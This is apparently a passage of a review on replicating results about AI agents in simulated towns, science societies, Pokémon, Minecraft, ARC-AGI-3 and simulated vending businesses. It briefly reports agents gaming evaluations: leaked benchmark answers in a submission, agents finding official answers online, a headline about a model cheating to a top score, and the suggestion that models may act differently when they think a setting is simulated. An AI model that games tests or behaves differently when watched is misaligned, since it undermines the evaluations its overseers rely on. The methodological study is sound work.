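No independent team seems to have rebuilt the simulated town from "Generative Agents" and counted again how many agents came to the party. Researchers have instead reused the paper's agent architecture, which stores an agent's experiences and lets it reflect on them. GovSim, for example, shows that this architecture can run in another setting, but it does not test whether news of a party would spread.

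The party happened in a single run, so nobody knows how often agents would organise one. A second team could run the town 20 times with different random seeds and record how many agents hear about the party and how many attend. Testing whether the memory system matters would require another set of runs without it. Park and colleagues removed parts of the memory to compare how believable the agents seemed in interviews, not to test whether the party still took place.

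The AI Village, which the non-profit Sage runs through AI Digest, raises a different problem because its agents work on one group goal after another and the models change over time. For AI Digest's *Research Robots*, the goal was to find out how far ready-made models had come in automating scientific research, and the agents ran on GPT-5, o3, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1.

AI Digest does not appear to have given an earlier goal to a later group of models as a controlled repeat. Without such repeats, nobody can tell whether the agents have improved or received an easier goal. AI Digest cannot rerun the original group because Sonnet 3.7 is no longer available. It could still give the research goal to two villages at once, one with current models and one with the oldest models still available. Two villages per group would be better, since each village is only one run.

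### From one laboratory to 35

A study of AI research agents came closer to a built-in replication because it expanded in stages, from one human laboratory operating the agents to five and then 35. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) summarises the study's preprint, *A Society of AI Scientists* by Ahmad and colleagues. Over 12 weeks, 936 agents wrote 936 studies, shared them on a preprint server and reviewed each other's work. The human operators chose topics and budgets but were not supposed to write code or edit papers. About two-thirds of the agents ran on Claude models.

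Ideally, the stages would show which habits of the first laboratory appeared again in the later ones. Maier's account permits only a partial answer.

- **Correcting one's own claims.** In the first laboratory, 20 of 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims, 32 times in total. Maier gives no such rate for the stages with five and 35 laboratories. The habit did appear at least once in the final week, when an agent audited its own submission, found leaked benchmark answers and withdrew it. But it did so 100 seconds after an editor had warned of similar faults, so this was hardly spontaneous.
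- **Valuing negative results.** Agents cited negative results as often as positive ones, but only after both earned the same credit. This habit may therefore depend on the reward system and not on the agents alone.
- **Formal peer review.** One laboratory founded a journal in the last week of the study. No later stage followed in which other laboratories could have founded their own.

The stages would not be independent replications even if every habit had returned at each one. All the laboratories used the same server and chat workspace, so new agents could read what earlier agents had written and copy their habits. Many agents also came from the same model families, which Maier says gave them the same blind spots. An independent test would need several communities that start from nothing and have no contact with each other.

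The quality of the work did not carry over from the first laboratory to the others. Two Gemini models compared 202 agent studies with matched human preprints and rated the agents' work about two points higher, on a ten-point scale, for experimental rigour. The agents' overall advantage came entirely from the first laboratory, which had a structured process for replicating results. Papers from the other 34 laboratories did not differ significantly from the human ones. These ratings may be unreliable, because the Gemini models saw only text, and all 21 text-only AI judges tested in the same study failed a simple check with scrambled text.

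When the agents recalculated each other's headline results from saved output files, they reproduced every claim they tested, but reproducing the numbers did not confirm the conclusions. A guest editor at the agents' journal then turned 276 of the reviewers' criticisms into scripts and ran them on the original data. Major criticisms overturned the headline conclusion in 77 of 156 cases, and minor ones did so in 24 of 120.

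## Have achievements in game worlds been reproduced?

Agents using models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have finished Pokémon games several times, so different teams have clearly reproduced the basic achievement. It is harder to say how much the models themselves contributed, because almost no two playthroughs used the same scaffold. The scaffold's effect is easiest to measure on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, where one model scored 62.7% with one scaffold and 99.9% with another.

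### Why an unchanging game gives different results

Games avoid most of the problems of shops and live websites. The program doesn't change, the team can reset it to the same starting point, and there are no customers or prices to vary between runs. *SpeedrunBench* (Fujinuma, Kamahori and colleagues, 2026) treats its nine games as deterministic, so a saved list of button presses plays back identically, frame by frame. Outsiders can then check an achievement without access to the model, but a replay doesn't show that the agent would succeed again.

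A new run with the same model can still go differently if the scaffold changes, because the scaffold also controls what the agent sees of the game. Researchers usually run old console games in an emulator, a program that imitates the console. The scaffold can read the game's memory through the emulator and give the agent facts that a human player has to work out from the screen, such as the character's coordinates.

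Results also depend on whether agents start with an example recording. In one of Fujinuma and colleagues' tests, seven models received a slow recording of 9,498 frames and had 200 attempts to improve it, and all ended between 8,412 and 9,428 frames. When six models had to find a route without a recording, five finished 3.8 to 4.9 times faster than they had with it, and the sixth never reached the goal. Two laboratories could therefore disagree about whether agents find fast routes simply because one supplied an example.

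### Three Pokémon projects, three scaffolds

In a Pokémon game, the player explores a map, trains creatures to fight and collects eight badges before the final battles. *The PokeAgent Challenge* (Karten, Grigsby and colleagues, 2026) compared the scaffolds of the three best-known Pokémon projects as they stood in mid-2025.

| Project | Information besides the screenshot | Tools | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
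| Claude Plays Pokémon | Location, walkable tiles, team statistics | Pathfinder, knowledge base | Summaries in files, knowledge base |
| GPT Plays Pokémon | Location, team statistics, money, tile colours | Buttons, a minimap the agent builds | Goal tracker, notepad |
| Gemini Plays Pokémon | Positions of objects, properties of tiles, where the character can walk | Code execution, tools the agent writes, pathfinding agent | Notepad, map markers, "mental map" |

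All three projects paused the game while the model was thinking. They also counted "steps", "actions" or "turns" without a common definition. Gemini 2.5 Pro took 106,505 steps to finish Pokémon Blue, and GPT-5 reportedly took 6,470 to finish Pokémon Red, a nearly identical game. This sixteenfold gap doesn't measure how much the models differ. According to *Insights into Claude Opus 4.5 from Pokémon*, nobody had compared full playthroughs by all the models on one scaffold, partly because each project's developer had free access to only one company's models.

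Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports two complete runs of Pokémon Blue. The first took 813 hours, with a scaffold that changed along the way, and the second took 406.5 hours with a fixed one. The second run shows that the agent could finish without anyone adjusting its tools when it got stuck. However, the fixed scaffold probably included lessons from the first run, so it may have suited this game unusually well. The model also changed between runs, from an experimental version to a later preview version, so nobody can tell how much of the time saved came from the scaffold, the newer version or luck.

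Later runs are better evidence of what Gemini models can do with less help. *A Year Late, Claude Finally Beats Pokémon* reports that Gemini won with progressively weaker scaffolds. In early 2026, one run on Pokémon Blue had no minimap, no ready-made agents for pathfinding and boulder puzzles, and no precomputed data on where the character could walk. The agent could still write its own Python scripts to find a route. The later wins came from newer models, so Gemini 2.5 Pro might have failed under those conditions.

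An agent can also build much of its own scaffold while it plays, as in Continual Harness, an experiment summarised in *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026). Starting from scratch, the agent made up most of the difference between having no scaffold and having one made by experts, although the small model Flash-Lite stalled below 20%. A second team repeating this kind of experiment can keep only the starting scaffold the same.

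### Claude across model generations

Claude Plays Pokémon came closest to holding the scaffold fixed while the model changed. Claude Sonnet 3.7 got stuck around two obstacles in Pokémon Red, the Team Rocket Hideout and a gym behind a tree that the player has to cut down. On a nearly constant scaffold, the next four models, from Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5, reached the same point faster but got no further in the story.

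Opus 4.5 passed both obstacles in late 2025. By then the scaffold labelled the hideout's spinning floor tiles as obstructions and waited for the character to stop spinning before it took a screenshot. Both changes made the hideout easier, so passing the gym is better evidence that the model had improved. In the gym, Opus 4.5 still walked in circles for about four days, left, and found the tree only after returning.

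Such episodes make the number of steps in a single run a poor measure of ability. In Silph Co., an office building in the game, Opus 4.5 took about 50,000 steps to find a key that lay on the floor, and picked it up on what seemed a random visit. It then spent 112,000 steps in a mansion. Opus 4.6 reached Victory Road, the last maze, in about 30,000 steps in total. This is a large improvement, but Opus 4.5 would have looked much better if it had found the key early by luck.

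Opus 4.6 remained stuck in Victory Road for months because it didn't recognise the floor switches it had to push boulders onto. In May 2026, Opus 4.7 finished the game with a scaffold that had two new tools, one to zoom in on the screen and one to store screenshots. *A Year Late, Claude Finally Beats Pokémon* credits the model's better vision, because Opus 4.7 could see the switches without zooming in. Viewers who commented on the post pointed to other advantages. The agent could press more buttons per step, and by chance it never had a creature that knew the move Dig. Earlier Claude models had used Dig to escape from caves, which reset the puzzles they were working on. The developer had also removed some help, including a second Claude that criticised the player's decisions.

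None of this casts doubt on Opus 4.7's win. To test why it won, someone would have to run Opus 4.6 with the new tools, and nobody is known to have done so. Several runs of each model from a saved position at the entrance to Victory Road would cost far less than full games and would test the obstacle that stopped Opus 4.6.

### A partial repeat of the vision-only claim

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in 2026, it said the model had beaten Pokémon FireRed, a remake of Red, with "a minimal, vision-only harness". According to Hu (2026), in *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased*, Anthropic published no code, step count, cost or number of attempts. Hu therefore wrote a scaffold of about 800 lines. On each turn, the model received one screenshot and its own notes. It could press buttons and rewrite the notes, and every 20 turns it summarised its history. The game did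 not pause while the model thought.

In Hu's only FireRed run, Fable 5 won the first badge after 1,785 turns, which cost $65.40. Hu's conclusion that finishing the game at this pace would be a matter of budget, not capability, goes too far, since Opus 4.6 also made quick progress before it spent months in the last maze. The run does confirm that Fable 5 can make real progress from screenshots alone. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol has beaten FireRed with a vision-only scaffold, in a run streamed by GPT Plays Pokémon. A second developer's model has thus matched the full claim, although the two scaffolds may differ.

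Hu's logs also show that the model had help from its training data. At turn 78, it wrote in its notes that it would have to collect an item called Oak's Parcel, which the game did not mention until turn 219. The prompt included an instruction not to rely on remembered knowledge of Pokémon. Hu then ran the same model and scaffold on Pokémon Crystal, which is set in a different region. After 763 turns and three starts, the agent had not crossed one of the game's first roads.

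Hu takes this as a sign that the model plays well where it remembers the game in detail. The FireRed notes are strong evidence that it remembered the plot, but the Crystal test is weaker evidence that memory explains its success. The agent kept its notes when the game restarted, so a mistake in them could have spoiled all three attempts, and that road may also be harder to cross. GPT-5.1 has finished Crystal with a scaffold that included a minimap. Hu proposes testing a version of FireRed with a rearranged map, which would be fairer because the plot and graphics would stay the same.

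### Pokémon under common rules

The PokéAgent Challenge, a competition that Karten and colleagues held in 2025, gave every team the same task of building an agent to play Pokémon Emerald up to the first gym, a route with 15 milestones, while the game ran in real time. Six of the 22 teams with valid entries finished.

| Player | Time (h:min:s) |
|---|---|
| Best human speedrunner in the study | 0:18:00 |
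| Heatz (winner) | 0:40:13 |
| Hamburg PokéRunners (second) | 1:14:43 |
| Average human player | 1:22:05 |
| Anthonys (third, fastest with a language model choosing the actions) | 1:29:17 |
| Deepest (fifth) | 2:04:29 |

The ranking depends on whether runs are compared by actions or by time. Deepest needed 649 actions, the fewest of the six, while Heatz needed 1,608 but carried them out much faster. Heatz had a language model write scripts for each part of the route, then used the scripts to train small neural networks, so no language model chose the moves in the winning run.

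Each team built its own system, so the competition compares whole systems rather than models. To compare models, Karten and colleagues ran five on the organisers' scaffold. Gemini 3 Flash finished in about 2 hours 24 minutes on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 finished every time, but took between 6 hours 25 minutes and 20 hours 45 minutes. A team that ran it only once could have reported either time. Times in a real-time game also depend on how quickly the model provider's servers respond, which no replicator can hold constant.

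Karten and colleagues found that the models made almost no progress without a scaffold. General-purpose coding agents had game tools but lost track of where they were in the story. This is good evidence that the scaffold mattered for the models of 2025, although the organisers were comparing a system built for Pokémon with products built for programming. Fable 5's badge suggests that newer models need much less help, but even Hu's scaffold kept notes and summaries.

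Fujinuma and colleagues more recently compared models on a single scaffold in Pokémon Blue. Claude Opus 5 reached the first badge in 160,021 frames, GPT-5.6 Sol in 283,474 and Grok 4.6 in 477,140, compared with about 40,435 for the human record. Claude needed the fewest frames here but was slower than the Gemini and GPT models in the PokéAgent test. The two results don't contradict each other, because the models, game, scaffold and measure all differed.

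### Minecraft

Minecraft has no fixed story, so researchers have to decide what counts as an achievement. The agent in *Voyager* (2023) used GPT-4 to choose its own tasks, write code to carry them out and check the results. It saved successful programs in a skill library to reuse. The paper reported that it travelled 2.3 times as far as other agents and advanced faster.

The evidence that the skill library helps is weaker than the evidence for the overall result. *Voyager* reports three trials with the library and three without it. All six reached the first three milestones, but only one, which had the library, reached the fourth. If the library made no difference, a single success would still come from the library group half the time. Voyager's lead over other agents also depends on how well the team adapted those agents, because no existing language-model agent worked in Minecraft without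 changes.

*VoyagerVision* (2025) adds image input to Voyager, which used a text-only model. That makes it a new agent, so its results would not show whether Voyager's figures hold. A direct replication would keep the text input, run both versions many times in the same set of generated worlds, and count how often each reaches the fourth milestone. It would probably have to use a newer model, since GPT-4 is due to be retired in October 2026.

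*Project Sid* (2024), by the company Altera, makes broader claims about Minecraft societies of 10 to more than 1,000 agents. It reports that agents took on specialised roles, followed and changed collective rules, and spread culture and religion. Altera calls the results preliminary. Because the agents in a society interact, even a society of 1,000 counts as only one run.

As with the naming game, the agents may also be repeating patterns from the model's training data, here about farmers, taxes and missionaries. Researchers could check this by running the same agents with communication switched off. If the agents still divided into farmers and guards, the roles would not have come from the society. The spread of a religion is easier to test. Researchers could invent a belief that appears in no training data, give it to a few agents in each of several separate societies, and count how many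 others hold it later.

### Two scores for one model on ARC-AGI-3

The ARC Prize Foundation designed ARC-AGI-3 to test how agents learn games they have never seen. The agent gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal. Its score depends on how many levels it completes and how many actions it needs compared with people. On 3 September 2026, the foundation published *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which reported results for one model on two scaffolds, using a semi-private set of games.

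The Standard harness gives every developer's model the same minimal interface. The model decides what to write in its notes, and only those notes carry over through the game. The Provider Adapter uses features that the model's developer built. For Astra, it preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations, so the model can build on earlier work. The reasoning setting in the table controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

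| Reasoning setting | Standard harness (%) | Provider Adapter (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7 | 98.6 | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 | 61.5 |

The two best scores come from different reasoning settings. At the same setting, the Provider Adapter adds at least 35.9 points over the Standard harness. It also makes the setting almost irrelevant, since Astra scored higher on the Provider Adapter with no extra reasoning than on the Standard harness with the most. The Provider Adapter cost less at every setting, about $17,000 to $23,000 compared with $26,000 to $50,000 for the Standard harness.

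OpenAI had already found a similar effect in July with GPT-5.6 Sol. The official scaffold at the time discarded the model's reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages when the history grew too long. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and compacted the history, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize, which was not testing a model of its own, later found a large gain with a newer model and different games. The effect of the scaffold is therefore one of the better-replicated findings about agents in games, at least for OpenAI's models.

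It may extend to Anthropic's models. *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims that score for Opus 5 on Strands Agents' own scaffold, compared with an official score of 30.16%. But Strands Agents was testing its own product, and the two scores aren't directly comparable unless it used the same games as ARC Prize.

The Standard harness is the better choice for comparing models, because they all get the same interface. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how widely this point was missed when Astra was released. Many reports, including TNW's own, set Astra's 99.9% on the Provider Adapter against GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% on the Standard harness. That difference of 92.1 points splits into two parts:

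99.9 − 7.8 = (62.7 − 7.8) + (99.9 − 62.7) = 54.9 + 37.2.

Astra scored 54.9 points higher than Sol on the same scaffold, and the remaining 37.2 points came from changing Astra's scaffold and reasoning setting. Astra's lead could be larger or smaller if both models used the Provider Adapter, but measuring it would require Sol's score with that adapter on the same semi-private games.

The Provider Adapter score is more useful for predicting what a customer can get from Astra, because OpenAI recommends the adapter's features to developers and uses them in its own products. A low score on the Standard harness doesn't show that Astra can't solve the games, any more than a person's poor result without a notebook would show that they can't do long calculations. But ARC Prize wants to know whether a model can manage with only the notes it chooses to keep, which it can't test with the extra features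 turned on.

The Standard harness score is also easier for another laboratory to investigate, because outsiders can read the notes that the model carried forward and look for the point where it lost a rule or a plan. The Provider Adapter preserves reasoning that even ARC Prize cannot see, so if a later run scored much lower, nobody outside OpenAI could check whether that reasoning had changed.

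## What do shared, standardized setups make repeatable?

GPT-6 Astra got two very different ARC-AGI-3 scores on the same kind of games, so teams can share an environment and still run different experiments. To run the same experiment, they need the same starting state, tools, prompts, simulated customers and suppliers, budget, stopping rule and scoring code. The organisers also have to publish these settings and change the version number whenever they alter one, so that other teams can match them.

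### Vending-Bench 2, item by item

Andon Labs has published most of the rules of Vending-Bench 2, its simulated vending machine business.

| Item | Vending-Bench 2 |
|---|---|
| Starting state | $500, one machine in San Francisco and a separate storage space |
| Tools | Email, internet search, notes, reminders, and tools for moving stock |
| Prompt | Published; tells the agent that only its final bank balance counts |
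| Suppliers | Simulated; may overcharge, promise one deal and deliver another, deliver late or go out of business |
| Customers | Simulated; respond to price, weather, season and day of the week, and may demand refunds |
| Budget | One simulated year, usually 3,000 to 6,000 messages |
| Stopping rule | The end of the year, or more than 10 consecutive days without paying the $2 daily fee |
| Score | Final bank balance, averaged over five runs |

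Results depend a good deal on how the simulated suppliers behave. Andon Labs, quoted in Futurism, said GPT-5.1 trusted suppliers too much and once paid one that had gone out of business. If another team rebuilt the simulation with honest suppliers, the same model would probably do better.

Outsiders could write such a simulation from the published rules, but they apparently can't run the original. *AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists Vending-Bench as not open source. For the first version, described in *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) released only the software that lets one agent delegate work to another. Nobody outside Andon Labs can therefore rerun a leaderboard entry. Epoch AI copies its scores from the same leaderboard, so they are not a second measurement.

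One of the tools also depends on the live internet, where agents look for suppliers. In the first version, a wholesaler replied only if its email address was real, and the reply drew on current information about the company. If the second version works similarly, an agent could find different wholesalers next year.

Andon Labs now labels the first version "deprecated", possibly because of how it limited and scored runs. Each run stopped after 2,000 messages, so an agent that sent more messages per day had fewer days to sell anything. The score was net worth, which included unsold stock at its wholesale price, so agents could score well by accumulating stock they had not sold. Of the ten runs by the two best models, only one ended with more cash than the initial $500, and it was not the run with the highest net worth. Andon Labs says it simplified the score so that agents know exactly what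 to optimise, and added the unreliable suppliers and refund demands after operating real machines.

Shi and colleagues list three other simulated shops with public code and promise to release AutoVend on publication. An AutoVend agent manages 20 vending machines for 180 days, starting with 40,000 yuan. Five models ran three times each in the same fixed simulation, alongside a conventional stock-control program that uses no language model. The program ended with about 211,000 yuan. GPT-6.1 Sol beat it in all three runs and averaged 309,000 yuan, while the other four models never beat it and averaged between 92,000 and 148,000.

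The program is also useful for replication because it makes the same decisions every time. A second laboratory could run it first, at almost no cost, and check that it ends with the same balance. If it didn't, the laboratory would know before paying for any model runs that its copy of the simulation was different.

### Frozen copies of websites

Websites are more complex than a simulated vending machine, and *TIMEWARP* showed how strongly a redesign can affect an agent. In *REAL*, Garg, Caples and colleagues built replicas of 11 popular sites, including Amazon, Gmail, Airbnb and Uber. They fixed every price, message and availability status and locked the date, so an agent looking for a room in December always sees the same rooms. Opening a particular web address resets a site to its starting state.

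REAL has 112 tasks. If a task requires the agent to change something, the software compares the site's saved data before and after the attempt, and every required change must match exactly. Garg and colleagues describe an agent that had to buy two items but put only one in the cart before checking out. Comparing the saved data catches this error regardless of what the agent reports. If a task asks for information, a language model grades the answer against written criteria, so those scores could shift if the grading model changed.

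Researchers can also create faults on demand, such as a slow network or a failure to find a driver on the ride-booking site, and give every agent the same fault.

Two published results allow a small comparison between laboratories. Garg and colleagues report that GPT-4o completed 14.29% of REAL's tasks. Kara and colleagues, who used REAL to study network failures, got 17.0% for GPT-4o when they injected no failures. If both teams ran all 112 tasks, the results differ by three tasks, which chance could easily explain. The scaffolds may have differed, and two low scores can be close even if the agents solved different tasks, but few tests on live websites allow even this comparison.

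REAL's replica sites need no login and have no bot checks, so a high score is weak evidence of how often real sites would block the agent. Garg and colleagues also host the sites for everyone, which spares other teams the setup but means that any change on the server affects every laboratory at once. Teams should therefore report the version of the sites with each published score.

### Common agent runners

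A common runner is software that starts agents, records what they do and scores them in the same way for every team. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) introduced one, called HAL, for nine existing tests of coding, web use, scientific work and customer service. These tasks are much shorter than running a shop, but teams repeating them face many of the same problems. Before HAL, only two of the nine tests had results for at least four of the HAL team's chosen models on the same scaffold. HAL's first 21,730 task attempts cost about $40,000.

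A runner can't prevent providers from changing commercial models without notice, a problem Kapoor and colleagues also encountered. Services that resell access to many models may also use one name for versions stored at different numerical precisions.

The provider used to run a model may have affected its Vending-Bench score. According to Aigazine, Andon Labs first tested Kimi K2 Thinking through a third-party service, then repeated the test through the developer's own service. The second score was higher and put Kimi ahead of every other open-source model. Chance could explain part of the increase, since runs vary so much, but a replicator should record the provider as well as the model.

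Reruns on HAL have changed scores too. CORE-Bench Hard tests whether agents can reproduce the results of published research from its code and data. Princeton University's *HAL* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 did far better on this test with a scaffold that uses Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, than with the team's earlier scaffold. The new run scored 77.8% under automatic grading, and correcting the grading manually raised the score to 95.5%, with no change in what the agent had done. The team then declared the test solved. The rerun was not independent, because the leaderboard's own organisers reported both scores.

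A shared setup can also make a mistake look like a successful replication. While reading logs, Kapoor and colleagues found that a scaffold in the official code for TAU-bench, a customer service test, included test questions among its worked examples. They discarded the results from that scaffold, but other laboratories that used it could have got the same inflated scores. HAL publishes its logs, so outsiders can look for such faults without paying for new runs.

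HAL has since grown to 26,597 attempts, but the Princeton University team has paused adding new models while it works on measuring reliability. Outsiders can still use the runner, but HAL has no scores for the newest models.

### What standardization costs

Simulated people can behave differently when a different model plays them. In the first Vending-Bench, GPT-4o wrote the suppliers' emails and estimated how strongly customers would react to each product's price. Suppose a newer model plays the supplier and bargains harder, so a can that cost $1.00 now costs $1.20. An agent that sells it for $2.00 earns 20% less per can, even though the agent has not changed.

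Organisers can avoid this by using an open-weight model and keeping a copy, or by replacing the model with a formula, as AutoVend does for its customers. A formula never changes, but agents can't haggle with it, so it is useless for studying whether they give in to pressure. If the organisers have to switch models, they can run the same agents with the old and new suppliers and publish the difference in results.

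New benchmark versions interrupt a series of results. Claude 3.5 Sonnet led the first Vending-Bench with an average net worth of $2,218, but comparing that with a Vending-Bench 2 balance doesn't measure progress, because the stopping rule, suppliers and score all changed. The human reference also changed, from an actual run to an estimate. In the first version, one person played for five hours and ended with $844. For the second, Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000, roughly four times GPT-6 Astra's record.

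Organisers can connect two versions with bridging runs, in which they run several models on both and look for a consistent relationship between the scores. If one model averages $2,000 on the old version and $5,000 on the new one, the new version might add $3,000 to every score or multiply it by 2.5. A second model that averaged $1,000 on the old version would help decide between these, since the first rule predicts $4,000 and the second $2,500. If the two models swapped rank by more than chance could explain, no conversion would work, and the versions would be measuring different abilities. Organisers have to do the bridging runs before the old models retire, and outsiders can no longer do them with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A conventional program like AutoVend's could serve as a permanent bridge, but it would show only how the change affected that one strategy.

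Models may also recognise Vending-Bench 2, because its published prompt names the agent Charles Paxton and gives two street addresses. Kapoor and colleagues observed agents finding the official answers online in eight cases on AssistantBench, a set of web research tasks.

HAL encrypts its logs to keep them out of automatically collected training data. Organisers can also change the names and addresses, or keep some simulated worlds private and compare scores on public and private ones. Outsiders can't rerun a private world, but the organisers can publish it after replacing it with a new one.

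A fixed scaffold may favour one model. Backlund and Petersson kept theirs simple partly for this reason, but a simple scaffold can still be unfair. In most of their experiments, the agent could see only the last 30,000 tokens of its history. GPT-4o mini did worse when they gave it more, but the limit might have held back a stronger model that could use the extra history well.

In HAL's results on Online-Mind2Web, the set of tasks on live websites, Claude models did better with the BrowserUse scaffold and OpenAI's models did better with SeeAct. A laboratory that used only one scaffold could have mistaken a good match between model and scaffold for a better model. The remedy is to run every model on both scaffolds and report all the scores, but this can be expensive. The HAL team left Claude Opus 4.1 out of this test because it expected the runs to cost about $20,000.

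### Do simulated results predict live ones?

A simulation can be perfectly repeatable and still give the wrong idea of what an agent would do in a real shop. Anthropic describes Project Vend as a test of how the Vending-Bench research carried over to the physical world. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, later said that models behave "very differently in real life compared to in simulation", according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Do Well in Simulations, Falter in Real-World Shopkeeping Test*. But no one seems to have published a controlled comparison of the same model, prompt and tools in a simulated shop and a real one.

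The available comparisons are much looser. Futurism contrasts the vending machine that went bankrupt at the Wall Street Journal with Claude Opus 4.6, which turned $500 into about $8,000 in the Vending-Bench 2 simulation. But the newsroom test took place before Anthropic released Opus 4.6, and the reporters were trying to make the machine fail. Gemini 3 Pro ended the same simulation with just under $5,500, while ZenML reports that a Gemini model lost $6,000 running the Stockholm café before a GPT model replaced it. Even if the café also used Gemini 3 Pro, running it involved managing staff and fresh food, so its losses are weak evidence of what Gemini would earn from a vending machine.

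Comparing behaviour is more informative than comparing profits. The best-known fault of the agent that ran a real shop was giving discounts when customers pressed it. This fault could not have appeared in the first Vending-Bench, which simulated customers with a formula, so they could not ask for discounts. A high score there therefore could not predict how an agent would treat persuasive customers.

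Vending-Bench 2 does include customers who demand refunds, but agents there may respond in the opposite way to the agent in Project Vend. *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* reports that Claude models have had the highest rates of refund refusal across versions of the benchmark. In the second phase of Project Vend, refunds tripled after Seymour Cash arrived. Someone relying on the simulation would have expected far fewer refunds. But the two sets of results may come from different Claude models, and the simulated agent's prompt makes its bank balance the only measure of success. Running the same model with the same prompt in both settings would show whether the setting itself makes the difference.

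If it did, one possible cause is that the model treats the simulation as a game. The same article reports that Andon Labs' co-founder thinks it is unclear whether models reliably distinguish simulated situations from real ones. Researchers could test this by adding or removing signs of a simulation, such as implausible email addresses, while keeping the business the same.

Andon Labs added late deliveries and refund demands to Vending-Bench 2 after seeing what happened in its real deployments, so the simulation's resemblance to the real machines is not evidence that it predicts them. To test prediction, researchers would have to score several models in the simulation first, then give each one a real shop and compare the two rankings. The rankings would match exactly by chance one time in 6 with three models and one time in 24 with four. Each model would also need several shops, or a good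 location could decide its rank. Andon Labs' office machines could not provide such a ranking, because they had different customers and none had made a meaningful profit.

Researchers can also test the simulated customers separately from the agent. Shi and colleagues fitted AutoVend's customers to sales records from real vending machines, then simulated eight later weeks that they had left out of the fitting. They restocked the simulated machines to match the real ones and compared simulated with real sales at 67 machines. Total simulated sales were within 0.7% of the real total. Weekly predictions for individual machines were much less accurate, with errors that added up to 47% of sales, but they were still better than using each machine's recent average as the prediction, which gave errors of 56%.

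They did not check how customers react to price. In AutoVend, a product's weight in customers' choices is proportional to

(price / reference price)^(−ε),

where Shi and colleagues chose values of ε between 2.4 and 3.5 for different types of location. A price 10% above the reference lowers the weight by 20% at the smallest value and 28% at the largest. If real customers are less sensitive than this, an agent that learns to keep prices low in the simulation would give away profit in a real shop. AutoVend is therefore better evidence of how well agents manage stock than of how well they set prices.

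Andon Labs' digital clones, which are simulations that branch from a real business, could test both the simulated customers and the agent. In the conference talk *Vending-Bench*, Petersson (2026) presents the operating histories of real shops, cafés and radio stations as material for repeatable tests. A team could start 20 copies of a shop from its records of 1 June, let the original model run each for a month, and check whether the real June sales fall within the range of the copies. If they fall far outside it, something in the clone is wrong. Even if they fall inside, the clone has passed only one test, for one shop and one month. It could still be wrong about a new agent that raises prices or stocks different goods, because the records don't show how the real customers would have reacted to those changes.

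## How can the same claim be tested in a different setting?

Ten laboratories that get the same result on Vending-Bench 2 could all be confirming a quirk of its simulated suppliers, because they share the same setup. To learn whether a claim holds more widely, a team has to test it with different tasks, customers or software. This kind of test, called a conceptual replication, doesn't require access to the original premises, scaffold or retired model, so outsiders can often attempt one when they can't repeat the original study. But a team that changes many things at once may be unable to tell what its result means for the claim. The following procedure reduces that risk.

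1. State the claim as cause and effect. "AI shopkeepers are pushovers" names no cause, whereas "customers who insist pay less than customers who ask once" does.
2. List the features on which the effect should depend. An agent can give in on price only if it has the authority to change prices.
3. Keep those features and change the others, such as the goods, the prompt and the tools.
4. Add a control that lacks only the supposed cause.
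5. Decide before the first run which results will count as agreement, as disagreement, or as neither.

Mistakes in the second step are the hardest to notice. When students replaced GovSim's fish with household rubbish, they may have changed a feature that mattered, because naming a large number ruins the lake in the original version but keeps the house clean in the new one.

### Deciding what counts as agreement

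Social scientists dealt with the fifth step in the 1990s, using simulated agents that followed simple fixed rules. In *Aligning Simulation Models*, Axtell, Axelrod and colleagues (1996) tested whether Sugarscape, a simulation in which agents move, eat and trade, could reproduce the results of a much simpler model by Axelrod. In that model, villages on a grid copy cultural traits from their neighbours, and are more likely to do so the more traits they already share. Several cultures can survive indefinitely, and a large grid can end up with fewer of them than a medium-sized one.

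The team gave Sugarscape the same copying rule as Axelrod's model, stopped its agents from moving, and compared the number of surviving cultural regions in the two models in 12 cases. In 11 of them, there was no statistically significant difference. In the other, a grid of 20 by 20 villages, Sugarscape averaged 9.23 regions and Axelrod's model 16.25. The team traced the gap to a difference it had noticed earlier and considered too small to fix. Sugarscape gave every agent one turn per round, while Axelrod's model picked an agent at random each time, so some agents acted several times before others acted at all. The gap disappeared once both models picked agents in the same way.

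Axtell and colleagues distinguish three standards of agreement. Numerical identity means the results are the same numbers. Distributional equivalence means statistical tests can't distinguish the two sets of results. Relational equivalence requires only the same pattern, such as an outcome that falls as the population grows. Even before the correction, Sugarscape met the relational standard on the 20 by 20 grid, because it had fewer regions there than on the medium-sized grid.

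The relational standard makes sense for most conceptual replications with language-model agents. We have no reason to expect the same average discount from a snack fridge and a travel agency, but if pressure causes discounts, it should raise them in both.

The paper also warns that if "agreement" means a test finds no significant difference, teams have an incentive to run fewer simulations, because that makes agreement more likely. The researchers tentatively suggest requiring teams to show that the difference is smaller than a limit chosen in advance.

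With the two models aligned, the team could change one feature at a time. When it let the agents move, the average number of surviving cultures fell from 21.3 to 1.1. Axelrod's finding therefore depends on villages staying in place. Someone who knew only the original model could easily have overlooked this condition.

### Rebuilding reported incidents

*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar procedure to news reports of agents that caused harm. Its system, ROGUE-AI, uses AI agents to find reports, check them against primary sources and rebuild the incidents offline with invented data. The checking matters because 76 of the 253 incident records needed correction and two contradicted their sources.

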